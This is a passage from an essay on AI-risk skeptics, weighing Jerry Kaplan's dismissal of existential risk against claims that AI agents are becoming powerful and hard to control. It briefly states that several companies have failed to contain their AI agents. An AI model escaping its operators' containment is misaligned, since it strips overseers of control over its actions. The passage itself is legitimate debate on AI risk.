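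Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, doubts that AI will be hard to control but not that it will be powerful. The political scientist Yascha Mounk notes in his interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that Kaplan has at times suggested that something like AGI may already exist. Kaplan calls the existential risk "made-up" and puts it on a level with aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. But several companies have recently failed to contain their AI agents, and we have no such experience with aliens. To defend the comparison, Kaplan needs to argue that these failures won't become much worse as the agents improve.

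Nothing Kaplan told Mounk suggests that he turned to the claim that AI will be safe after giving up the claim that it will be weak, and none of the other skeptics made that shift in 2026. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor already doubted both that AI will be powerful and that it will be hard to control. Marcus largely kept the first doubt and never held the second about LLMs. Some of the people most clearly surprised by the new capability results were already worried about AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.
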